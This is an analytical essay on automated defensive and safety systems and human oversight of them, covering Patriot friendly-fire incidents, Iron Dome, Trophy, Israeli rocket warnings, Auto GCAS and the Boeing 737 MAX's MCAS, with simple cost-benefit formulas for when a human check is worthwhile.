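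The official investigations put little blame on the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. In Britain, the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. But if a crew can follow the rules and still kill two allies, the rules are at fault, and the Ministry of Defence called them insufficiently robust.

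### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In another incident during the invasion, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US F-16, and the pilot attacked its radar, believing it belonged to the enemy. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports the mistaken tracking, while the Defense Science Board mentions only the pilot's error. A battery can put people in danger without firing, because a pilot who knows that a missile radar is following the aircraft has seconds to decide whose radar it is and may attack a friendly one.

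After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a human check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

Hawley writes that in early April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire at once.

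The battery fired a PAC-3, an interceptor that uses its own seeker in the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The collision killed the pilot.

According to Hawley, the system was aiming at an object that did not exist, and nobody ever identified the F/A-18 as anything, so even a perfect transponder might not have saved it. The Defense Science Board instead says that the system had classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile, though it warns that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Better identification equipment would prevent a repeat of what the Board describes, but preventing what Hawley describes would require a way to confirm that a target exists, such as a second radar.

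An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The check was also poorly designed. A single order both prepared the launchers and released them to fire, so the director could not prepare them without also giving permission to fire.

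### Separating the errors

| Incident | Equipment | People | Rules and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Transponder failed without warning the aircrew | Battery crew fired without waiting for the path to change | Missile description too broad; Mode 1 codes missing; return route planned without regard to Patriot positions |
| F/A-18 | Interference created a false track | Director released the launchers unintentionally; nobody aborted the interceptor | Automatic mode left on behind launchers in standby |
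| F-16 | Battery mistakenly tracked a friendly fighter | Pilot took the battery for an enemy one | Little public information |

The false track is the clearest case of a Patriot malfunction. In the Tornado shooting, the battery's computer applied its criteria as written, and the broken part was in the aircraft. Like the Phalanx accidents, this shooting would not appear in a count of the weapon's own breakdowns.

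McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses the Tornado case to argue that reliability and safety are different. The thesis applies a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, who treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and accidents tend to happen when the model is wrong. The Patriot crew, for example, believed the jet was a missile. McCarthy does not analyse the F/A-18 case, but the method fits it even better, because the director had a wrong model of his own batteries.

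This approach is better at finding contributory factors than at ranking them. One way to rank them is to ask which single change would have prevented the accident. The Ministry of Defence says that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the loss of the Tornado and that a delay in firing probably would have. It says only that better communications would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Several of the eight factors could therefore have been present without causing the accident if the aircraft's transponder had worked or the Patriot crew had been told to wait.

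The two labels also had very different records. If Hawley's and the Board's figures are combined, nine of the ten engagements with supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, while the only engagement with a supposed anti-radiation missile was not against a real one. These numbers are tiny and leave out any tracks that crews rejected, but they suggest that one setting should not cover both labels.

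Suppose that p = 0.9 for the ballistic missiles, that a false action and a missed threat do equal harm, and that a reviewer catches half of the false targets. By the formula for V, a check is then worthwhile only if it makes the battery miss fewer than about 6 per cent of real missiles. If a missile that gets through does ten times as much harm as a wrongful shot, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. With a minute or less to decide, a check could easily make the battery miss more than that. For anti-radiation missiles, p was probably much lower, so a short wait would have been easier to justify.

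### Why people watch reliable machines badly

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job consisting of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of work and that the Army should not have expected otherwise.

Sustained attention is tiring, and hardest to maintain when nothing unusual happens. When a machine works well for months, its operators come to believe that checking is unnecessary, so they check less. Because they no longer do the task themselves, they lose practice and have a weaker grasp of the current situation. When something goes wrong, they notice later and take longer to step in. Automation can also add to their work, since a more complex system has more indicators to watch.

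Better reliability does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because operators get less practice at catching errors when the machine makes fewer of them. In the formula for V, the share of false targets that the reviewer catches (r) falls as the machine improves.

For about 20 years, US policy had required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

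Hawley wants crews to learn when to trust the system and when to scrutinise it more closely, through long hands-on practice with difficult cases. They should understand how its algorithms classify targets, so that they can recognise tactical situations it handles badly. Before 2003, training concentrated on certifying people to join a crew, and the Army's own board criticised it for favouring rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such drills make operators brittle in the same way as the software. He also wants people to stay in the job long enough to become good at it, and developers to test designs with skilled operators while the designs can still be changed.

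Hawley acknowledges that this programme has limits. Simulators can keep skills fresh, but it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which those skills matter most. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, and suspects that people may not be able to supervise one reliably. If he is right, training will raise r but may not raise it enough, and commanders' decisions about when to permit automatic mode at all will matter more.

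Hawley's argument rests on close knowledge of one system, not on a controlled comparison of crews. His 1992 warning gives it unusual support, because it described the kinds of error that followed eleven years later. But he says that specialists like him can predict what kinds of mistake people will make much better than how many they will make or when. A commander therefore cannot use his account to estimate how many aircraft a better-trained crew would save.

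He does not oppose automation either. In a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, operators who distrust the system and insist on reviewing everything could let missiles through. He wants crews who can tell when to rely on the system and when to check it, and he doubts that the Army has trained many.

### What changed after 2003

The most drastic change came immediately after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get approval when the target is a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles during the invasion, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles either, so the restriction was never tested against such an attack. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

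The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, with new software, displays and training. It also recommended fixing Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for controllers to send every aircraft a test query after take-off, and for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's transponder failed. Either measure might have alerted the crew of the Tornado that was shot down, who could then have followed the procedures for flying without a working transponder.

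The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight to the engagement process, included cases like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still reassigned people before they became proficient. During operational tests of later software, crews still had similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script.

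Those tests are the most direct evidence of the results, and they are not encouraging, but they do not give a misclassification rate. Estimating one would require the Army to publish how many friendly aircraft its batteries tracked and how many they wrongly classified, including the errors that someone caught. A long period without a shootdown might reflect better crews, tighter restrictions or fewer launches.

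### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

CENTCOM first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" for the loss of the three F-15Es, which went down at about 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026. The phrase covers fighters as well as missile batteries, but some commentators assumed that a battery was responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said a Kuwaiti Patriot had probably shot them down and discussed its software, although earlier reports had blamed a fighter.

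By March 3, people familiar with the case said ground-based missiles were no longer the leading theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was under suspicion. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cited Wall Street Journal sources who said a single pilot may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

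Unverified video of the incident appears to show an attack at close range. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) notes that the pilot could probably have recognised the aircraft by sight at that range. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind.

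The evidence that a fighter pilot shot down the three jets is fairly strong, since the two outlets' sources agree and the damage fits that account. But it consists of anonymous sources and unverified video, and it does not explain why the pilot fired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers losses up to at least September 2026, gives the cause only as friendly fire, citing CENTCOM. CENTCOM is also investigating the loss of an F-16 off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, on December 4, 2026. People familiar with the initial review attribute that loss to another American fighter, according to Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026).

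### How well people identify aircraft

If the reports from Kuwait are right, a trained pilot in clear daylight mistook friendly aircraft for enemies three times within minutes. The standard procedure should have prevented this. The former pilot said that a pilot first queries the other aircraft's transponder. If there is no friendly reply, the pilot flies close enough to look at the aircraft, and even then needs some sign of hostile intent before firing.

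A similar procedure failed in 1994. Two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq queried two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, received no usable reply and tried to identify them by sight. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 gunships and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board, as EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* recounts. Like the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the pilots were identifying aircraft themselves rather than supervising an automatic system, so Hawley's account of passive monitoring cannot explain every human mistake.

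A visual check is valuable because it does not rely on the transponder, but it is not fully independent when the same person also makes the transponder query. A pilot who has just received no friendly reply has a reason to expect an enemy, and may see one in an ambiguous shape. A check by a second person who does not know the result of the query, or by a controller with a separate record of friendly flights, would be more independent. The Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked that kind of help in 2003 because its links to headquarters were weak.

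Human error is therefore a poor argument for removing people or for trusting them with a quick glance at the machine's own display. A pilot with a mistaken belief can repeat the mistake until the missiles run out, but other pilots do not automatically share that belief. By contrast, any Patriot battery using the same broad description of an anti-radiation missile in 2003 could have mislabelled a descending jet in the same way, and the United States and its allies deployed up to 62 batteries in the war.

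## Iron Dome against rockets and Trophy on tanks

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, has an easier identification problem than Patriot. Most of the rockets that armed groups in Gaza and Lebanon fire at Israel have no guidance, so once the motor burns out, their path depends only on gravity, wind and air resistance. A computer can calculate where such a rocket will land, so the system can hold its fire if the rocket is heading for an empty field.

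### Predicting where a rocket will land

Without air resistance, a rocket at height z, with upward speed v_z and horizontal speed v_x, stays in the air for another

t = (v_z + √(v_z² + 2gz)) / g

seconds, where g is 9.8 m/s², and lands a distance of v_x·t further on. At a height of 1,000 m, with both speeds at 200 m/s, it will land about 9.1 km away after 45 seconds. If the radar overestimates both speeds by 1 per cent, the predicted landing point moves by about 170 m, which could be the difference between a field and a street.

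The prediction is therefore an area, which *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) calls the "polygon". This area shrinks the longer the radar tracks the rocket, but waiting leaves less time to intercept.

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 interceptors, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that if a rocket's predicted landing area overlaps a protected area, the software compares more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds. The software allows for no-fire zones, falling debris and friendly aircraft. The interceptor then flies to the planned meeting point, finds the rocket with its own radar and explodes beside it.

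Iron Dome's designers chose to ignore harmless rockets mainly to save money. Israel's defence minister had demanded that each interception cost less than $100,000, and the military had observed that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt people, according to *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018), an article in *Moment* magazine.

### What the filter saves

Suppose 30 of 100 rockets are heading for protected areas, and a battery fires one interceptor at each rocket it flags as dangerous. The figures below are illustrative.

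| Filter | Interceptors used | Dangerous rockets ignored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 5% of the 70 harmless rockets | 33.5 | 0 |
| Misses 2% of the 30 dangerous rockets | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| Makes both errors | 32.9 | 0.6 |

Even with both errors, the filter saves about 67 interceptors, or about $3.4 million at $50,000 each. The missed rockets matter more than the wasted interceptors, but failed interceptions could matter even more. If one interceptor in ten fails, about three additional dangerous rockets get through.

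Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they halved the share of dangerous rockets missed to 1 per cent by doubling the share of harmless rockets wrongly flagged to 10 per cent, the battery would use 3.8 more interceptors and engage 0.3 more dangerous rockets. The extra interceptors would cost about $630,000 for each additional dangerous rocket engaged, which is probably worth paying if the rocket would have hit an apartment block.

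This trade-off is worse when interceptors are scarce. In May 2021, militants launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack, according to CEPA, a think tank on European and transatlantic security. With the original error rates and the same share of dangerous rockets, a battery would need about 43 interceptors for such an attack. If it fired two at each rocket it engaged, it would need about 86, more than the 80 that four full launchers hold.

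Figures from one weekend in July 2018 illustrate how the filter works. Militants fired about 200 rockets and mortar shells, of which 73 landed in open areas and Iron Dome intercepted 37, according to news reports in CSIS's *IDF Deploys Additional Iron Dome Defenses* (2018). But these counts leave out about 90 projectiles and do not show how many rockets the filter misjudged.

Evidence about interceptions is better but still weak. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg give success rates of 84 per cent for the 2012 Gaza conflict and 91 per cent for the 2014 conflict. They warn that Israel restricted reports of where rockets landed, and that both sides had reasons to distort the numbers. Some scholars disputed the official rates in 2013. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg think those challenges were mistaken, but expect declassified data to give a more accurate picture.

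Deaths per rocket are harder to distort. Ynet's *Trigger fingers*, a 2017 article based on interviews with Israeli air defence officers, reports one death for every 90 rockets in the 2006 Lebanon war, before Iron Dome, and one for every 750 in 2014. The improvement is large, but the wars differed and warnings had also improved, so interceptors cannot account for all of it.

### What the operators approve

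Accounts of Iron Dome's automation contradict each other. Moment reports that the designers left people out of the firing decision because there would be less than 15 seconds to make it. Hall (2015) also writes in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger* that the computers decide, although operators can take over.

Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, who commanded a shift at a battery near Eilat, told Ynet that there was "no such thing as auto-pilot". When four rockets came from Sinai one night in February 2017, he studied the radar data, asked a technician what he was seeing and decided to intercept. This took 14 seconds. Defense Update similarly reports that the software recommends a firing plan and that launching begins when the operator approves it. The operator can also pick another plan or a particular launcher.

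Other reports don't establish that Iron Dome is fully automated, though they can seem to suggest it. After visiting a battery in 2023, The Jerusalem Post reported that interceptors launch almost as soon as a rocket meets the criteria, and that soldiers beside the launchers get no warning. But the control centre was elsewhere, so someone there could have approved the launch.

Iron Dome can probably work in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the choice depends on the type of threat, how close it is and the operational circumstances. Kisilov's account is good evidence that crews used semi-automatic mode in 2017, because he was describing his own decision. How often they use automatic mode is less clear, although a large barrage would be the obvious time to do so. Both sides' accounts may also be biased, since the military likes to praise its soldiers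 and engineers like to praise their machine.

An operator with only a few seconds cannot recalculate a trajectory. Kisilov said he had to check that the object was a rocket, not a bird, and that it threatened Israelis rather than being part of the fighting inside Sinai. The technician's data differed slightly from his own, which made the check a little more independent than a second look at the same screen. But Kisilov had only four rockets to consider. The Israel Defense Forces article *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* says soldiers have less than seven seconds per decision, and in a saturation attack they would have to make many such decisions at once.

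### When Iron Dome fires by mistake

On the night of March 25, 2018, Iron Dome misidentified machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise as rockets heading towards Zikim, an Israeli community near Gaza. Batteries launched about 20 interceptors according to Gross's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, or ten according to Ahronheim's *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (2018). Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters.

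Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who then led Israel's air defences, said neither a person nor a technical fault was responsible. The air force had made the system more sensitive because of unrest at the border, and the bullets followed a path like a rocket's. He said the crews had five seconds to decide (Zitun, *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*). If they approved the launches, they missed the false alarm, probably because the display gave them little reason to suspect one.

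Haimovich defended the decision to fire, and the threshold p > F / (F + M) supports it. If a wasted interceptor costs $50,000 (F) and a rocket on a town does $5 million of harm (M), it is worth firing at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a real threat. He also said that in an emergency he would hold fire against some threats he would intercept in quieter times. This also makes sense, because when interceptors are running out, wasting one may let a real rocket through later, so F approaches M and the threshold rises towards one half.

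The harm from a false alarm can exceed the price of the interceptors, because the alarm can contribute to an attack on people even if the interceptors hit nothing. About two hours after the launches, an Israeli tank fired at two Hamas observation posts. The military said it took all fire towards Israel seriously, and Gross suggests that it may have wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel.

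Aircraft are a more direct danger. Unlike an unguided rocket, a drone or jet can turn, so its current course does not show where it will end up. In May 2021, Iron Dome shot down an Israeli Skylark drone, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). During the same conflict, an interceptor chased an Israeli F-15. Crews on the ground noticed the mistake and ordered the interceptor to self-destruct seconds before impact, according to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021). The jet's crew learned of it only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage. When a Patriot battery mistakenly fired at a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, nobody managed to stop the attack after launch.

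An interceptor can also kill someone when the threat is real. In August 2024, interceptor fragments killed an Israeli sailor on a patrol boat and injured two others during a Hezbollah attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli Navy sailor killed, two hurt by interceptor missile amid Hezbollah attack*. Better identification would not have prevented the death. The battery had fired at a Hezbollah drone, and investigators suspected a rare malfunction, Israel National News reported.

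### Trophy and the soldiers beside the tank

Trophy protects a single armoured vehicle. Rafael, the company that developed Iron Dome, makes it for Israeli tanks and troop carriers, and the US Army has fitted it to Abrams tanks. A radar on the vehicle detects an incoming rocket or missile, and a computer calculates whether it will hit. If so, Trophy fires a blast of metal projectiles that destroys the threat a short distance away.

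A rocket fired from 100 m away at 250 m/s arrives in 0.4 seconds. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a flash, which leaves almost no time to judge what the flash was. The crew therefore make their decision when they switch Trophy on. If it makes an error, they can switch it off only in time to prevent the next one. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that on an unmanned vehicle, Trophy apparently shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. The vehicle loses some protection so that Trophy doesn't fire unsupervised, which is easier to accept when nobody is inside.

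Trophy's main danger is to soldiers on foot, who often walk close to tanks in towns. Fragments from the countermeasure or the destroyed rocket can hit them even when Trophy works as intended. A rocket that strikes the tank can injure them too, so the relevant comparison is with the danger near an unprotected tank under the same attack.

Designers limit the danger by having the system ignore projectiles that will miss. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2019), a data sheet from Rafael's US partner, says this saves ammunition and reduces the chance of collateral damage. Electronic jamming can also help. According to Defense Daily, a US Army official said jamming could defeat up to 90 per cent of guided anti-tank missiles without endangering soldiers on foot. But jamming does nothing against an unguided rocket-propelled grenade.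 Commanders can also keep soldiers at a distance, or leave the system off when soldiers have to stay close. Boulanin and Verbruggen found little public information about the rules armies use.

The US Army's first tests of Trophy were not demanding. In 2017 it ran 46 live-fire tests, seven of which measured the danger from fragments to soldiers on foot, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The programme manager changed or dropped any test of the system's basic abilities in which the manufacturer did not expect an interception to succeed. A high success rate in such tests is weak evidence of how the system would perform in battle, where the enemy chooses the shots. Defense Daily reported that the Army had not used combat-ready vehicles or realistic scenarios, and that Trophy and two competing systems had often failed to perform as advertised.

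Trophy did better in later tests. DOT&E reports that the Army fired 39 inert and live threats at a working Abrams, sometimes with gunfire, concrete walls or other vehicles nearby. The office concluded that Trophy was effective except at certain ranges and in certain types of engagement, which it described only in classified reports. DOT&E's *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program* also warns that a successful interception can still leave the vehicle damaged or its crew hurt.

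Much of the evidence for Trophy's apparently excellent combat record comes from the companies that sell it. ASDNews' *Final Trophy Active Protection Systems Delivered to US Army* (2021) repeats their claim that Trophy had made "numerous" interceptions since 2011 without any injury to crews or soldiers on foot, or damage to vehicles. The claim omits the number of interceptions, how often anyone was standing nearby and how often Trophy fired at nothing. Even 50 interceptions near soldiers without an injury would be statistically compatible with a true injury rate of almost 6 per cent.

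Israel's military reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when its Merkava tanks carried Trophy, than in Lebanon in 2006, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. They add that Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014. The comparison makes it plausible that Trophy saved tanks, but it does not show how many, because Israel fought a different enemy on different ground in 2014.

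### Warnings without a person in the chain

Israel uses similar radar data to tell people to take shelter. In 2014, Lieutenant Colonel Levi Itach, head of the army's early warning branch, said in The Times of Israel's *Behind Israel's rocket warnings, an alarmingly complex system* that his soldiers received notice of a launch after about five seconds, with a rough target area that shrank as the radars followed the rocket. A rocket with a range of 40 km flies for about two minutes. The system was set to give people 45 seconds to reach shelter, so it could refine the target area for up to 75 seconds before sounding the siren.

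Waiting longer to sound the siren would send fewer people to shelters unnecessarily but leave those in danger with less time. As a precaution, the software tripled the size of the predicted area. The siren sounded automatically by default, but soldiers could decide whether to sound it when the area only touched the edge of a town.

Israel can now issue some warnings with no human in the decision chain. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write that a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. They mention this only briefly, as a model for American missile defence, and do not explain who handles borderline cases.

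People closest to Gaza may have only 15 seconds to reach safety, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*, so a five-second human review of a warning would use up a third of that time. A false warning frightens people and takes a few minutes of their time, but it injures few people and destroys nothing.

False alarms still do some harm. If 30,000 people spend ten minutes in shelters, they lose 5,000 hours between them. After repeated false alarms, people may also start to ignore sirens, including those that warn of real attacks. Israel has reduced this problem by dividing the country into smaller warning zones, increasing their number from 25 in 2006 to 235 by July 2014.

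The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms 'unnecessarily' sound in Sderot, border towns* reports that machine-gun fire from Gaza has set off sirens many times, and that in at least one case Iron Dome did not fire. The threshold for sounding a siren can reasonably be lower than the threshold for launching an interceptor, since a false siren usually costs less than an unnecessary launch and people can leave the shelter when nothing happens.

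### Cheap errors and short decisions

| | Public warning | Iron Dome | Trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cost of a false action | Needless trip to a shelter | Wasted interceptor, about $50,000 | Wasted countermeasure if nobody is near |
| More serious cost | People ignore later sirens | Loss of a friendly aircraft | Injury or death of a bystander |
| Time for a human check | Seconds, taken from the time to reach shelter | About 5 to 15 seconds | Practically none |
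| Remedy after a false action | Tell people they can leave | Self-destruct order, if someone notices in time | None for that shot |

Trophy always acts without human approval, whereas Iron Dome's crews have approved launches, because Trophy has less time to respond. The harm caused by errors doesn't explain this difference. A false action by Trophy can injure a soldier standing a few metres away, while a stray interceptor usually costs only money, so Trophy would be the least automatic of the three systems if armed forces automated only on that basis.

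The lack of time justifies automatic fire once a commander has decided to use Trophy, but not using Trophy everywhere. A false action would do little harm in open country with nobody nearby, but in a street it could kill soldiers or civilians close to the tank, whom the crew inside may not be able to see. Soldiers on foot therefore need to know whether Trophy is on, and the crew need to know where those soldiers are.

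## Automatic emergency action in aircraft and nuclear reactors

Some automatic defences do not have to identify an enemy. A fighter jet's computer can pull the aircraft away from a mountain, and a reactor's protection system can stop a chain reaction, whatever caused the danger. A false activation usually does little harm, such as a few seconds of unwanted climbing or the loss of a day's income from a power station. This makes these systems some of the easiest cases for automatic mode. But automatic functions that seemed just as simple contributed to two airliner crashes and a blackout across Spain and Portugal.

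### How a fighter avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot faint. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98 per cent of them. The laboratory helped develop the system, so its estimate may be optimistic.

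An earlier system on the F-16 only warned the pilot, so it could not help one who had fainted. Its warnings usually came late, and some were false, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site.

Auto GCAS has a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, when the predicted path touches the terrain, the controller abruptly rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the jet is clear. Fighters climb well enough to need only this manoeuvre. Versions for slower aircraft must also choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right.

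The system waits until an attentive pilot would normally have acted. A jet flying at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive loses 125 m of height a second. At speed v, a pull-up at n times the force of gravity follows a curve with a radius of roughly v² / (g(n − 1)), or about 1,600 m for this jet at 5 g. The jet loses about 210 m before it levels out, plus 125 m if it needs a second to roll upright first. The recovery can therefore start as low as about 335 m above the ground, less than three seconds before impact.

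If the pilot had to approve the manoeuvre and had two seconds to answer, the request would have to come 250 m higher. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so many of those requests would be unnecessary, and an unconscious pilot would not answer the necessary ones. In the formula for the value of a human check, the share of real threats lost (L) would be close to 1 in the cases that matter most. Waiting to act also makes a false action less likely. A pilot in control would usually have pulled up by the time the system acts, so the probability of a real emergency (p) is high by then.

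### Why avoiding a crash comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three rules in order of priority. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for civil aircraft, explains them:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its readings of the aircraft's attitude (which way up it is), it switches itself off rather than risk steering into the ground.
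2. Do not interfere, or "do not impede". The system stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because a false action does more harm than it first appears to. Pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, and a system that is off misses every later threat. An unwanted pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot. The harm from a false action (F) includes both effects, as well as the few seconds an unnecessary climb usually takes. If F counted only those seconds, it would be tiny compared with the loss of a life and an aircraft in a crash, and the threshold p > F / (F + M) would favour acting on slight evidence.

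Pilots check that Auto GCAS is on before flying and can override it in the air, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article. This makes it a form of supervised autonomy, although the pilot may be unconscious when it acts and so unable to override it.

### Lives saved and unwanted activations

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin Israel credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The company was announcing a sale, but the figures are plausible because the Air Force Research Laboratory had earlier counted 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

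These cases are better evidence than most counts of lives saved, because a jet that needed an automatic pull-up was seconds from hitting the ground. It is harder to know whether a rocket that Iron Dome intercepted would have killed anyone. A few of the pilots might still have recovered by pulling harder than the automatic system's 5 g, since an F-16 can pull 9 g.

Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS for its F-16s but had not yet installed it, because its older jets needed new flight-control equipment first. In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot fainted at 20,000 feet and woke at 6,000 feet after repeated radio calls from another pilot, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). Another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea the following month. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming that crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the jet's mission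 computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

The US Navy has been slower than the Air Force to adopt automatic recovery. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* reports that the Navy has said Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. A decision not to install a system can therefore lead to a missed threat, but the resulting losses do not appear in that system's accident record.

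There is much less evidence on unwanted activations. In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighters. The true failure rate under those conditions is therefore probably below 0.2 per cent. But the tests measured whether the jet recovered when the system acted, not how often the system would act without cause in ordinary flying.

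*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes few nuisance activations in 53 test flights, totalling 61 hours, of a version for small civil aircraft. Even if there had been none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every 20 hours. Several years after installation began on the F-16, test pilots were still checking fixes for problems found in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. The case for Auto GCAS is strong mainly because the system saves lives and its errors are usually harmless, and less because of evidence that errors are rare.

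### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some rare conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. A wing loses lift if this angle grows too large. MCAS had a narrower task than most of the weapons described so far, and it was meant to prevent a crash.

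On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157.

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash has 89 findings and does not single out one cause (Bellamy, 2019). Its investigators found that a misaligned sensor had given false readings of the angle of attack. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which made it vulnerable to a single fault, according to a passage quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Because the false reading indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down.

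The pilots could counter this with switches on their control columns. But about five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the reading was still high. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times. MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted within three seconds had to correct about 0.8 degrees. If nobody reacted for nine seconds, the tail moved about 2.5 degrees. Each new activation could add to whatever the pilots had not corrected.

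Boeing had followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air crew took longer, and that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. Boeing had classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The Indonesian investigators concluded that this classification was based on wrong assumptions about pilots.

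| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for acting | Predicted path meets the ground | One sensor shows a high angle of attack |
| Response to doubtful data | Switches itself off | No comparison with the second sensor |
| After the first action | Stops when the jet is clear of the ground | Can push the nose down again after the pilot corrects it |
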